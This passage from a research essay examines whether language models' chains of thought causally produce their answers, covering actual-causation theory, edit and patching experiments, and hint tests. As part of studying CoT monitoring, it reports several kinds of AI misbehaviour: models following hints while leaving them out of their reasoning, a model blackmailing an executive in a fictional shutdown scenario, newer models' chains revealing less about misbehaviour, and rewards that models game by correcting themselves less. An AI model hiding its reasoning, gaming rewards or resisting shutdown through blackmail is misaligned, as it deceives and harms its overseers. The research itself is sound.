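Suzy's throw also passes the production test. If Billy does not throw, the bottle breaks only if she does, and her throw affects the bottle through her rock's hitting it. Billy's throw fails the test. The bottle depends on his throw when SH is set to 0, but in the actual case BH is 0 and would still be 0 if he had not thrown, so his throw had no influence along the path to the bottle.

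Lee and Bareinboim compare their definition with earlier ones. Beckers and Vennekens had proposed in 2018 that the alternative to a cause must not itself produce the outcome. That rules out the lever, but also Suzy's throw, because without it Billy's rock breaks the bottle. In 2021 Beckers compared the two alternatives only along the same path, in a definition known as CNESS. This restored Suzy's throw as a cause and the lever with it. A version that Beckers published in 2025, for models whose equations allow several outcomes, has the same fault. The table gives their results, where "right" means that a verdict matches common judgement:

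| Definition | Switch | Preemption | Overdetermination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern–Pearl (2001, 2005, 2015) | Wrong | Right | Right (in 2015, only as a joint cause) |
| Beckers and Vennekens (2018) | Right | Wrong | Right |
| CNESS (2021) | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Nondeterministic version (2025) | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Lee and Bareinboim (2026) | Right | Right | Right |

The new definition does less well on the four-variable version of the running example. It counts the chain as a cause and the check as not a cause. Lee and Bareinboim reach the same verdict on a circuit in which a control signal selects one of two inputs. But the definition also counts M = 647 as a cause, because it allows T to be a witness with the value 0, and the answer then follows M.

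We can code the example in the same way as the rocks. Let C be 1 if the chain has the total 647, and let M be 1 if the internal sum does. Let R be 1 if the chain supplies that total to the answer, and let N be 1 if the internal sum does. Then R := C, and N is 1 only if M = 1 and R = 0. These are the equations for Suzy and Billy, so the chain is a cause and the internal sum is not. This result requires both the intermediate variables, R and N, and a suitable choice of values.

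### What the chain and the answer leave open

Lee and Bareinboim also prove a limit that applies to other definitions. Suppose that a causal model leaves out whose rock hit the bottle and records only whether Suzy threw (X) and whether the bottle broke (Y). Billy's rock is a fixed part of the background. The bottle then breaks if Suzy throws, and also if she doesn't:

- Y := 1 if X = 1 or X = 0

The lamp has the same equation if we leave out its circuits. A definition that uses only equations and values must give the same result for identical models, so if it rules out the lever as a cause, it must also rule out Suzy's throw.

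Making Billy's throw a variable does not solve the problem. The bottle breaks if Suzy throws, or if Billy throws and she doesn't. This gives the same result as "Suzy or Billy throws" for every combination of throws, and that equation has the same form as the one for the two fires. Without variables for whether each throw hits the bottle, preemption looks like either a switch or overdetermination, depending on how we write the equation.

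Many tests of chains of thought record only the text of the chain and the final answer. Suppose a researcher changes the total in the chain from 647 to 648 and the model still answers 647. The model may have taken its original answer from the chain, with an internal sum as a backup. The chain may only have selected the route by which the model reached the answer, or the model may never have used the chain. Repeating the edit a thousand times would not distinguish these explanations, because the test doesn't record what happened between the chain and the answer. The same problem applies to the many answers that models seem to settle early and keep when researchers cut the chain short.

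One remedy is to measure something in between, as patching does. Another is to describe the outcome in more detail. Lee and Bareinboim give the example of a server to which Alice and then Bob send a file. If the server keeps the first file, only Alice caused the result. If it overwrites the first file with the second, only Bob did, and if it merges them, both did. All four definitions they apply to this example yield these verdicts. The difference between the policies disappears only if the outcome is described as "some file appeared", which makes the case like the two fires again.

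For a language model, the finer outcome would be "647, taken from the chain" rather than "647". The but-for test would then be enough, because without the chain the 647 would have come from somewhere else, which is a different outcome. But the model prints 647 either way, so a researcher would still have to look inside it to know which outcome occurred.

### Competing definitions

An obvious objection to the approach is that its definitions keep multiplying. Each new definition handles a known counterexample but tends to face another. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) quotes critics who describe the method as "induction from intuitions about an infinitesimal fraction of the possible examples".

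Lee and Bareinboim say their definition is, to their knowledge, the first based on structural causal models to get all the standard cases right. This is open to dispute because Andreas and Günther had already published a definition in 2022 that, by their own results, handles preemption, overdetermination and switches. Andreas and Günther remove facts from the causal model until the model no longer settles whether the effect occurs, then add the cause and see whether the effect follows, instead of asking what would have happened without the cause. They also require that the absence of the cause would not bring about the effect in the same way.

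If we remove the facts about both fires from the model and add one back, the model implies that the building burns, so each fire is a cause. In the lamp example, the equations guarantee light even after we remove every fact. The model therefore never leaves open whether the lamp lights, so the lever can't be a cause.

The disagreement between definitions matters less for chains of thought than it might seem. The definitions in Lee and Bareinboim's table agree on many simple cases, and when they disagree, the reason is usually identifiable. A researcher can report that the chain produced the answer but a backup process would have produced it otherwise, or that the chain only determined which route the model took to the answer. Either description is more useful than just saying whether the chain was a cause, and neither depends on which definition is correct.

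### The choice of variables

Verdicts can also change when someone adds a variable, as in the example of the boulder that makes a hiker duck. Lee and Bareinboim use variables for the boulder, the ducking and the survival. With these variables, the modified definition does not count the boulder as a cause of the survival, because without a boulder the hiker survives whether or not they duck. Andreas and Günther use separate variables for the boulder's coming loose and its rolling towards the hiker. If we hold the rolling fixed and undo the coming loose, the hiker has nothing to react to, doesn't duck, and gets hit, so the boulder's coming loose is a cause of the survival.

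The same thing can happen when a model makes a mistake in its chain, notices it and recovers. If one variable stands for writing the mistake and another for the mistake's presence in the text, a researcher could undo the first while holding the second fixed, a combination that could not occur naturally in a run. Lee and Bareinboim's definition rejects the boulder as a cause with either set of variables, because the rolling changes when the boulder stays put and so can't be a witness.

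Even the range of values a variable can take may affect what counts as a cause. In Dyrkolbotn's example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given only a half or a whole dose, the modified definition makes the two women a joint cause of Bob's death. If she could also have given none, Julie alone is the cause, and Jane is not even part of a cause. Dyrkolbotn asks why Jane's role should depend on what Julie might have done. A researcher who tests two sentences that both support an answer faces the same difficulty, because whether one sentence counts as a cause may depend on which replacements the researcher allows for the other.

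The philosopher Ned Hall called it "plainly silly" to make causation relative to a model. Lee and Bareinboim answer that the choice of variables makes explicit what people disagree about. Their answer works well where an experiment can decide between two models, as with the two versions of the check, but less well for Jane and Julie, where nobody disputes what happened. Halpern proved in 2016 that a verdict under the Halpern–Pearl definition can alternate endlessly between "cause" and "not a cause" as someone keeps adding variables. Lee and Bareinboim prove that this particular alternation cannot occur under their definition, but whether verdicts are stable in general is still open.

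### What counts as normal

People judge some cases differently even though their equations are identical. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's drink, but the assassin never added poison. The drinker survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, and both conditions hold. The equation is the same as for the two fires, so Lee and Bareinboim's definition counts the antidote as a cause of the survival, although most people would say it prevented nothing.

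Chains of thought often contain steps like an antidote given to someone who was never poisoned. For example, a model finishes a correct calculation, rereads it, finds no errors and answers. The answer is right if the calculation had no errors or if the rereading would have caught them, so the rereading counts as a cause of the right answer even though there were no errors to catch.

Halpern and others deal with such cases by ranking situations according to how normal they are. Normally an assassin does not poison the drink, so the antidote is not needed to explain the survival. Halpern uses the same idea to rule out switches as causes. Andreas and Günther side with critics who argue that what happened does not depend on what is normal, and that the amended definitions still face counterexamples. Lee and Bareinboim treat normality as a separate layer that anyone can add afterwards.

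Keeping it separate seems wise for language models because it is unclear what the normal state would be. It might be what the model usually does on similar questions, what its developers intended, or what a careful person would do. An auditor who chose the last would be judging the quality of the reasoning as well as its causal role.

### The cost of the search

Showing that something is not an actual cause means ruling out every possible witness. With n other variables, there are 2ⁿ sets to try, not counting alternative values and joint causes. In a chain of 30 sentences, each sentence has more than 500 million possible witnesses.

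Lee and Bareinboim's algorithm avoids much of this search when each variable has few direct causes and the paths are short. With at most three direct causes per variable, it typically took less than a second on random models of 20 variables. Its advantage over a plain search shrank as the number of direct causes rose. Language models don't meet the condition of having few direct causes per variable, since every token can draw on all the tokens before it.

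Urbaniak and colleagues replace the search with sampling. Instead of asking whether any witness reveals a dependence, they estimate how strongly witnesses reveal it on average. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Choose at random a few suspected causes to change and some witnesses to hold at their actual values.
2. Run the model with the suspected causes as they were, and again with them changed, using the same random draws.
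3. Score the difference in the outcome, and average the scores over many repetitions.

They tested a simpler version, which scores only the changed run, on many copies of the rock-throwing case joined together. An exact search hit its 60-minute limit at 17 variables. Sampling reached 73 to 145 variables, depending on the settings. It identified the right thrower in more than 85% of cases up to about 60 variables (an appendix puts that upper bound at 73 to 89). Guessing between two throwers would be right about half the time.

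Holding witnesses fixed raised average accuracy from 86.1% to 94.1% with the same number of samples. In a version of the bank example with some random decisions, Alice's sex scored higher than her credit with witnesses fixed (0.263 against 0.199) but lower without them (0.210 against 0.240).

This largely answers the objection that actual causation works only for toy problems. However, sampling can take as long as trying every set if only one rare witness reveals the dependence. The benchmark also repeats a single known structure, and the method needs a causal model to sample from. Researchers can rerun a language model as often as they like, but they still have to decide which variables to record and hold fixed.

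An average also blurs the distinction the theory was meant to draw between what caused an outcome and what did not. Urbaniak and colleagues apply their method to a traveller with two enemies, one who poisons the water and one who shoots a hole in the canteen. When the poison kills the traveller, the poisoner scores 1/3, but the shooter still scores 5/24. They welcome this because they think the shooter deserves some blame. Stated reasoning that did not produce a model's answer can likewise score well above zero, so a positive score is not enough to establish that the reasoning produced the answer.

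## When editing the reasoning changes how the model reaches its answer

Editing a chain of thought shows what the model does with the edited text, but the four views disagree about whether it also shows what produced the answer in the original run. To an interventionist, the model's response to the edit is itself a causal fact. On the mechanistic and actual-causation views, the response is only evidence about the original run, and poor evidence if the edit makes the model reach its answer in a different way. On Lewis's view, what the response shows about the original run depends on how similar the two runs are.

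### What the model does after an error

Kang and colleagues looked for such a change of route in GPT-OSS-20B. They wrote 256 chains in one fixed format, each adding a pair of three-digit numbers, and changed one number at a time. This is the test in which the model followed the change 39.3% of the time on average. They then let the model finish the chain after errors at 12 different places, which gave 3,072 continuations. Two people labelled a sample of 60, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled them all:

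| What the model did | People's labels | Claude's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added an unnecessary step that cancelled the error | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Kept the error in its working but gave the right answer | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In an example of the third kind, an edit changed 100 to 500 in the model's working for 252 + 175. The model then wrote "252 + 500 - 325" and got the correct answer, 427. Kang and colleagues take the third and last kinds as signs that the model was justifying an answer it already had. They take the first two as signs of real reasoning, but concede that a correction is ambiguous, because the model may have detected a conflict with an answer it had already worked out.

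Lanham and colleagues planted a mistake in the model's reasoning and counted how often the final answer changed. The many corrections are a problem for this test because the count does not distinguish a model that corrected the mistake from one that ignored the reasoning. Kang and colleagues add that a planted error can send the reasoning in a new direction, where the model may not behave as it did in the original run.

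*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* applied a similar test to 21,238 continuations from Google's Gemma 2 9B. Planted errors led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on school word problems, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning tasks. The paper infers that when the model still gets the right answer, the written chain did not causally determine it. That is fair for the edited run, but the model may have relied on its chain in the original run. On an easy problem, the model is more likely to catch the error and to have another way to reach the answer, so few planted errors would lead to wrong answers even if the model normally relied on its chain.

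The paper also tried to separate continuations that ignored the error from those that corrected it. The share classed as ignoring it ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the judging model's instructions, so the rate of wrong answers is much more reliable than any account of how the model avoided them.

### Freezing attention

Kang and colleagues focused on the second addition in each chain. For 111 + 435, for instance, the chain includes "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". When they changed only the second 511 to 611, the model followed the change 21.1% of the time, and when they changed only the first, it followed 9.4% of the time. When they changed both, it followed every time, even though the chain then contained the false equation 111 + 400 = 611. The model seems to respond more to disagreement between the two copies than to bad arithmetic.

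Kang and colleagues next patched the altered number into one layer at a time. Patches in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the altered result, while earlier and later patches mostly left the original result unchanged. They suggest that the early layers detect the mismatch and the later layers then draw on other parts of the text. In the experiments with made-up names, by contrast, text edits had more effect than patches.

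To test this, they controlled the attention weights, which determine how much the model takes from each earlier token. They recorded the weights on 20 other additions and imposed them on the 256 edited ones. The model followed the edit:

- 21.1% of the time with attention left free;
- 73.3% of the time with attention frozen to the pattern from unedited runs;
- 14.7% of the time with attention frozen to the pattern from other edited runs.

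Imposing weights from another run might disrupt the model, but the last condition, the control, shows that disruption alone does not make it follow the edit more often. The edit therefore appears to move attention away from the altered number, which the model would normally have used.

The result does not hold at the step where the chain first states the total. There, the model followed the edit less often with either kind of frozen attention than with free attention. Kang and colleagues suspect that freezing damages the model's normal processing, and that more sources support the original answer at that point. They also looked for an internal marker of the edit. Subtracting a direction associated with "doubt" raised the rate of following the edit from 21.1% to 56.6%, but edited runs did not on average contain more of this doubt than unedited ones, so Kang and colleagues call the finding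 inconclusive.

The evidence for the second addition is still fairly strong, because two very different methods, changing both copies and freezing attention, each greatly increased the model's reliance on the altered number. Changing both copies also does not interfere with the model's internal state.

### Frozen attention as a witness

In the running example, changing the written sum changes the answer only if the researcher holds the check at its actual value. Freezing attention works similarly. The researcher changes the number, holds the flow of information to its normal pattern, and tests whether the output changes accordingly. The attention pattern acts as a witness in the sense of the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.

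The likeness is imperfect. That definition holds a witness at the value it had in the run under study, whereas Kang and colleagues took their attention patterns from other sums. Their 73.3% is an average over 5,120 combinations of a sum and a pattern, so it doesn't establish what caused the answer in any one run. Attention weights are also a crude stand-in for the check, because they control where information comes from, but other parts of the network can still react to the altered number. Freezing all the attention weights also holds constant much that has nothing to do with checking.

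Unlike a structural causal model, a network may not keep working under every combination of values. On the first addition, attention from edited runs made the model write numbers that matched neither the original nor the edit.

Lee and Bareinboim's definition would rule out this witness because attention shifts in response to the edit. In the running example, their definition allows the internal sum as the witness instead. If the researcher changes both the internal sum and the one in the chain to 648, the answer changes, although changing either one alone leaves it at 647. The equivalent experiment on a real model, which Kang and colleagues did not try, would be to patch the internal sum while editing the chain.

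### A valid edit that misleads

Kang and colleagues describe their edits as changing the causal mechanism. An interventionist could reply that the mechanism stays the same, because the network's weights do not change and the rule that produces the answer always included a response to inconsistent text. On this view, the edits only trigger that part of the rule.

If the supposed cause is the text of the chain, an edit can satisfy Woodward's condition that an intervention affects the outcome only through the supposed cause, even when the model detects the edit. The model can detect the edit only by processing the edited text, so detection lies on the path from the chain to the answer. The condition would fail if the researcher also used the prompt to warn the model about the edit, because the warning could affect the answer without going through the chain.

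A null result from such an edit is therefore a true total effect. Replacing the second 511 with 611 usually makes no difference to the next number, which answers the question of whether a single altered figure could mislead the model. But the result doesn't reliably show how the model reached its answer in the unedited run, where there was no mismatch and the model may well have used the 511.

But if the supposed cause is the partial sum itself and not the text that states it, editing only one copy of the sum violates Woodward's condition. The edit changes the number but also makes the copies disagree, and that disagreement separately affects the answer, much as a patient's expectations can affect the result of a drug trial independently of the drug. Changing both copies removes the disagreement. Researchers therefore need to say which variable they mean to change before anyone can judge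 whether an edit is a proper intervention.

A model may detect an edit in this sense without being able to report it. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the chains of thought from four large reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-120B, and asked each model whether its chain had been modified. Accuracy was generally a little above the 50% expected from guessing, even when the second half of the chain had been deleted. Without a warning that edits were possible, the models did no better than chance. The edits were mostly deletions, paraphrases and irrelevant steps, which are harder to spot than a contradiction. Still, the shift in attention is probably an automatic response to inconsistent text, which models would learn from the many human mistakes in their training data.

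Mistaking a null result for unfaithfulness can also do harm in training. A developer might reward a model for changing its answer when someone plants a mistake in its reasoning, hoping to make the answer depend more on the reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) warns that a model can earn this reward by correcting itself less. On the number puzzle Countdown, models trained with such a reward explored less and corrected themselves less. They had become more sensitive to errors without necessarily relying more on sound reasoning.

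### Backup routes inside networks

Researchers met the same difficulty earlier, when they disabled parts of networks. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one attention layer was removed during factual recall, another layer's effect grew and partly compensated for the loss. The paper left open whether to hold the original layer or the one that compensated responsible for the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such "self-repair" across ordinary text, though it was noisy and incomplete.

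The usual description is that a backup switches on when the main component fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no switch is needed. They asked four models to judge statements true or false, and found in each model one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the strength of these core neurons' signal, λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. The contribution of a later unit r to the correct verdict followed a straight line:

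- E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core neurons, and γ_r is a fixed slope. Suppose, with invented figures, that own_r is 1 and γ_r is −3. The unit contributes −2 in the normal run, which counts against the verdict, and +1 when the signal is gone. It follows the same rule throughout, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a "counterweight". A researcher who compared only these two points would mistake it for a backup that switches on when the signal is gone.

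Of the 81 later units Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the effects at strengths in between fairly well. Their claim that this explains self-repair in general goes beyond their evidence, which comes from one simple task and one small circuit in GPT-2. They also chose units linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may differ among other units.

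If they are right, many supposed cases of preemption in networks actually involve counterweights. Unlike the second assassin, who acts only if the first fails, a counterweight is active in the normal run and pushes against the verdict. Deleting a core neuron removes both its support for the verdict and the opposition it produced, so the total effect of deletion understates the neuron's direct contribution.

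Kang and colleagues' results look more like a switch, since editing either 511 alone had little effect and editing both had a complete effect. But those figures count only the model's top choice, which can change suddenly even when the support for each option changes smoothly. The frozen-attention result is better evidence that the model changed how it reached its answer.

### The last line of a chain

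Edits can also mislead researchers about which part of a chain of reasoning matters. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models finished chains for school word problems, corrupted the first, middle or last third, and asked for the answer. For Qwen 2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, corrupting the last third cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting either of the other thirds did not reduce it. Researchers might naturally conclude that the final steps contributed most to the answer.

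However, each chain ended with a line stating the answer. When Garcia removed that line, corrupting the last third of the chain cut accuracy by only 4 percentage points, from 96% to 92%, compared with 76 points when the line was present. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing the line made the model much less accurate even before any corruption. Among the 76 problems it got right both with and without the line, removing the line shrank the drop from 97 points to 11.

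Garcia then combined correct and corrupted steps with right and wrong last lines. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B was:

| | Right last line | Wrong last line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted steps | 95% | 2% |

Garcia emphasises that the last line matters far more than the steps, but that comparison relies on cases where the last line is already right and the steps have almost nothing to add. When the last line is wrong, correct steps raise accuracy from 2% to 40%. Accuracy was 96% with correct steps and no answer line, and 95% with corrupted steps and a correct last line. Either the steps or the last line is nearly enough alone, so the answer is close to overdetermined, and a test that corrupts only the steps will miss their contribution.

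Larger models relied less on the last line. In one version of the test, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 gave the wrong answer stated in the last line 59% of the time, compared with 6% for the 14-billion version and 1% for the 32-billion version. Other models with 14 billion parameters did so more often, at 30% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 48% for Qwen3-14B. Garcia did not test the largest models, so the finding mainly concerns small open models, which researchers often use for this kind of work.

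When a model reads a finished chain, the last line is a direct cause of its answer. The line's position also matters. When Garcia put a wrong answer in a header before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time. But the last line has causes of its own. Garcia also had Qwen 2.5-3B write its own chains and stopped it partway. It gave the right answer 2% of the time after the first step and 27% after the third, compared with 56% with the full chain. The steps evidently built up the answer that the last line stated.

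The last line is therefore the nearest cause of the answer, and the earlier steps may affect the answer through it. Corrupting an early step while leaving the last line intact measures only the part of the step's effect that bypasses the last line, so finding no effect this way doesn't show that the step made no difference. Garcia presents these results as a re-examination of Lanham and colleagues' method, but in that method the model rewrote everything after the planted mistake, so the mistake could still affect the last line. The criticism applies better to tests that leave the later text in place.

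### Sentences the model might have written

*Thought Branches* seems to reach the opposite conclusion about last lines. When Alibaba's Qwen3-8B screened job applicants, 99% of chains containing the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection, yet the sentence had very little effect on the decision. But the two studies make different comparisons. Garcia replaced the last line with one that contradicted the reasoning, while *Thought Branches* compared the chance of each decision just before and just after the model wrote the sentence. By then, the earlier reasoning had largely settled the decision.

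The paper calls a change "on-policy" if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and "off-policy" otherwise. It compared the two in a fictional scenario in which a company plans to shut down the model, and the model has read emails about an executive's affair. Some of the model's chains of thought end in blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences into the chains expressing doubt, ethical concern or similar thoughts. Sentences they wrote or took from other chains had little effect on the rate of blackmail, while sentences the model generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

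This is good evidence that off-policy edits can understate the influence of a chain, but the sentences being compared also differed in content. The model's own sentences tended to fit the plan under discussion, such as "However, that's speculative", while many of the others were as general as "But I'm not sure". The model's own sentences may have worked better because they were more relevant. The pattern was also weaker on mathematics problems, where resampled sentences left the next lines of reasoning unaffected 32.3% of the time, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones.

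Resampling fits Lewis's idea of closest worlds well, because it keeps everything before the sentence the same and changes only the random draw. A handwritten sentence that the model would almost never produce belongs to a more distant world. Woodward's conditions do not require the new value to be likely, so they give no such reason to prefer resampling.

But resampling can show only the effects of text that the model might write. For 204 + 443, nearly every new chain would also reach 647, so the answer would stay the same and the chain would appear to have no effect. Editing the chain is the only practical way to find out what the model would do if the chain gave a different sum.

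When a deleted idea comes back, *Thought Branches* resamples repeatedly and measures the effect in runs where the idea never returns. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts and had almost no effect on blackmail, while statements of a plan had a larger effect. That larger effect may partly result from the method, since a run that never contains a blackmail plan is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever made the plan disappear.

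### Patches that create unnatural states

Text edits mostly risk hiding a real cause. Patches can also make something look like a cause when it normally has no effect. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's natural activations, plotted on two axes, all lie within a circle of radius r. A patch that combines the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another can lie as far as r√2 from the centre, where the network's activations never fall naturally. Grant and colleagues found departures from natural activations with all three common methods they examined.

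Some departures are harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. The researchers built a tiny network that assigns an input to class A if the total output of three units is above zero. One of these units is inactive for every natural input of either class. They then added the average difference between the classes to an input from class B, a standard way to test what a direction in the network encodes. The input switched to class A, but only because the inactive unit had become active. The test seemed to confirm an account of the network, but its result depended on a unit that is inactive for natural inputs.

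A patch can also have no visible effect in one context but change the output in another. Researchers can't test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing patches in several and reporting how far the patches depart from natural activations.

Grant and colleagues' main remedy applies to methods that learn where in a network to patch. It penalizes these methods for producing activations far from the average of natural ones that carry the same information. In an artificial task, this cut a measure of how far the activations departed from natural ones from 0.032 to 0.007, without reducing accuracy. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty also reduced the departure, and the patches worked as well as before. They acknowledge that smaller departures can still activate hidden pathways, and that they have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless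 ones.

Most of the patches to chains of thought described earlier replace all the activations at a token and layer with values from a real run, which avoids mixing coordinates from different points. But the surrounding text still comes from another run, so later layers receive a combination that may never occur naturally. Frozen attention has the same weakness, since it combines an altered number with attention weights that the model would not normally produce for it. The control with attention from edited runs does not rule out an effect of this mismatch, because those weights do suit an altered number.

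## When the reasoning leaves out something that shaped the answer

Researchers often call a chain of thought unfaithful because it leaves out something that influenced the answer. Suppose a prompt attributes one option to a professor, and the model argues for that option and chooses it without mentioning the professor. The chain is a poor account of why the model chose that option. It may still have been a cause of the answer, because the professor's opinion could have changed what the model wrote in the chain, which then led to the answer.

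### The hint test

Most of the evidence about omissions comes from the hint test, which has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain acknowledges the hint's influence.

The score is the share of switches in which the chain acknowledges the hint. *CRoS* uses hints that point to wrong answers, on questions the model answers correctly without the hint. It also uses open-ended questions, because a model is less likely to arrive at the hinted answer by chance without options to pick from.

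The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, which Barez and colleagues describe, the correct option in the prompt's examples was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains of thought contained arguments for the wrong answers and no mention of the pattern.

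Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and a piece of grading code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it switched its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Over 10,276 switches, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final responses. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, although final responses are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning.

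A low score can be harmless if the model rarely follows hints. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, therefore measured separately how often 11 models followed hints and how often they acknowledged them, using 60 questions for each model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but was average at acknowledging them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed them only moderately often but was the least likely to acknowledge them. It followed a hint without acknowledging it 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same wrong answer with no hint. The difference was 3 points for GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI shows users only summaries of GPT-5.5's chains of thought, which may account for some of the omissions.

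Newer models may reveal less in their reasoning. According to the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's chains of thought contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

### What counts as acknowledging a hint

The score also depends on who or what reads the chains. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three detectors to the same 10,276 switches. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to review the chains that the search had missed raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the chain treated the hint as a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7%. The gap between the last two was far larger for some hints than for others:

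| Kind of hint | Keywords plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer in the metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grading code | 80.6% | 77.7% |

The rankings also changed, with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B placing first of the 12 models with the panel and seventh with Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% with the panel and 74.8% with Sonnet. Chen, Benton and colleagues had found 39%, but they also used different prompts and a different version of the model.

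Many of the disagreements concern chains that mention the professor's suggestion of B, analyse the question and then also conclude B. The keyword search counts these chains as acknowledging the hint, but Sonnet often did not, because they present the analysis as the reason for the answer. Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter one seems better here, because in every sampled case the model had given a different answer without the hint. A chain that presents B as an independent conclusion is therefore probably misleading, even though it mentions the professor. The study had no human labels to check whether Sonnet applied the stricter standard correctly.

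### What the test leaves out

Comparing the answers with and without the hint tests whether the hint was a but-for cause of the answer. The test is good if the researcher rules out answers that would have changed anyway on a second attempt. It misses cases where the model relied on the hint but would have given the same answer without it.

The rest of the test checks a report. The researcher reads the chain but never changes it, so the result provides no evidence about whether the chain affected the answer. Let H be the hint, and suppose that the hint influences what the model writes, so that C := f(Q, H). Leaving out random influences, the answer could then come about in three ways:

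- A := g(Q, C), where the hint works only through the chain;
- A := g(Q, H), where the hint works directly and the chain has no effect;
- A := g(Q, C, H), where both routes operate.

In all three cases, the model can switch to the hinted answer and write a chain that omits the hint, and the test gives the same score. We learn no more about the chain's role when it acknowledges the hint. In the second case, a chain that credited the professor would pass the test despite having had no effect on the answer.

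### Testing the chains that fail

Zaman and Srivastava ran other tests on the chains that failed the hint test. They used three small models (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B), three sets of multi-step questions and three kinds of hint. One hint was a professor's opinion, another put the answer in the metadata, and the third marked the answer with black squares, as in the worked examples. For every combination, the chain failed to acknowledge the hint in about 80% or more of the switches. With two larger models, the rate fell as low as 65% on one set of questions.

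They first replaced each of these chains with an ellipsis. If the answer changed, the chain passed, and they counted it as faithful after all. The share that passed varied widely. With black squares as the hint, 61% of chains passed for Llama 3.2 3B and 72% for Qwen3-32B, one of the larger models. But for Llama 3.3 70B, the other larger model, only one of 659 chains passed when the answer was in the metadata.

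In the second test, unlearning, the researchers trained the model to forget one step of the chain, then asked it to answer without a chain. A chain passed if forgetting at least one of its steps changed the answer. With every hint and every set of questions, more than half of Llama 3.2 3B's testable chains passed. Gemma generally did worse, and on one set none of its 83 chains passed with the professor hint.

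Zaman and Srivastava take these results as evidence that many chains flagged as unfaithful are faithful in other respects. That is right, but the two tests support different claims. The ellipsis test is a but-for test of the written chain. Researchers can use the unlearning test only where the model gives the same answer with and without its chain, so the answer in those cases doesn't depend on having a chain. Passing the unlearning test suggests that a written step matches knowledge the model uses. This makes the chain a better description of the model's reasoning, but it doesn't make the chain a cause of the answer.

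The automatic judge that flagged the chains, GPT-OSS-20B, was also weak. It agreed with human labels on 80% of a sample of 100 switches, but it flagged only 31% of the chains that people thought acknowledged the hint's influence, and only 36% of the chains it flagged were ones people had labelled that way. These rates imply that people found about 16 acknowledgements in the sample, so a judge that never flagged any would have agreed with them 84% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B wrongly flagged almost as many chains as it missed, so the overall rate may be about right even though many individual labels are wrong.

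Some of the chains that passed the other tests might have deserved to pass the hint test too if their acknowledgements had been missed, and this could have undermined the argument. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the ellipsis and unlearning tests on chains that contained no words related to the hint. The results barely changed, apart from small drops in a few settings. For Qwen3-32B with the professor hint, one set of questions produced no such chains, even though the judge had flagged 55 of the 84 switches. Evidently the model often mentioned the professor without, in the judge's view, attributing its answer to the professor.

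### Whether the omission is only brevity

Zaman and Srivastava attribute many omissions to incompleteness, since any short text has to leave things out. They reason that if this is the explanation, the model should mention the hint in some other attempt at the same question.

They generated 128 responses to each question. Let n be the number that switched to the hinted answer and c the number of those that acknowledged the hint. The chance that at least one of k randomly chosen switches acknowledges it is

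- faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

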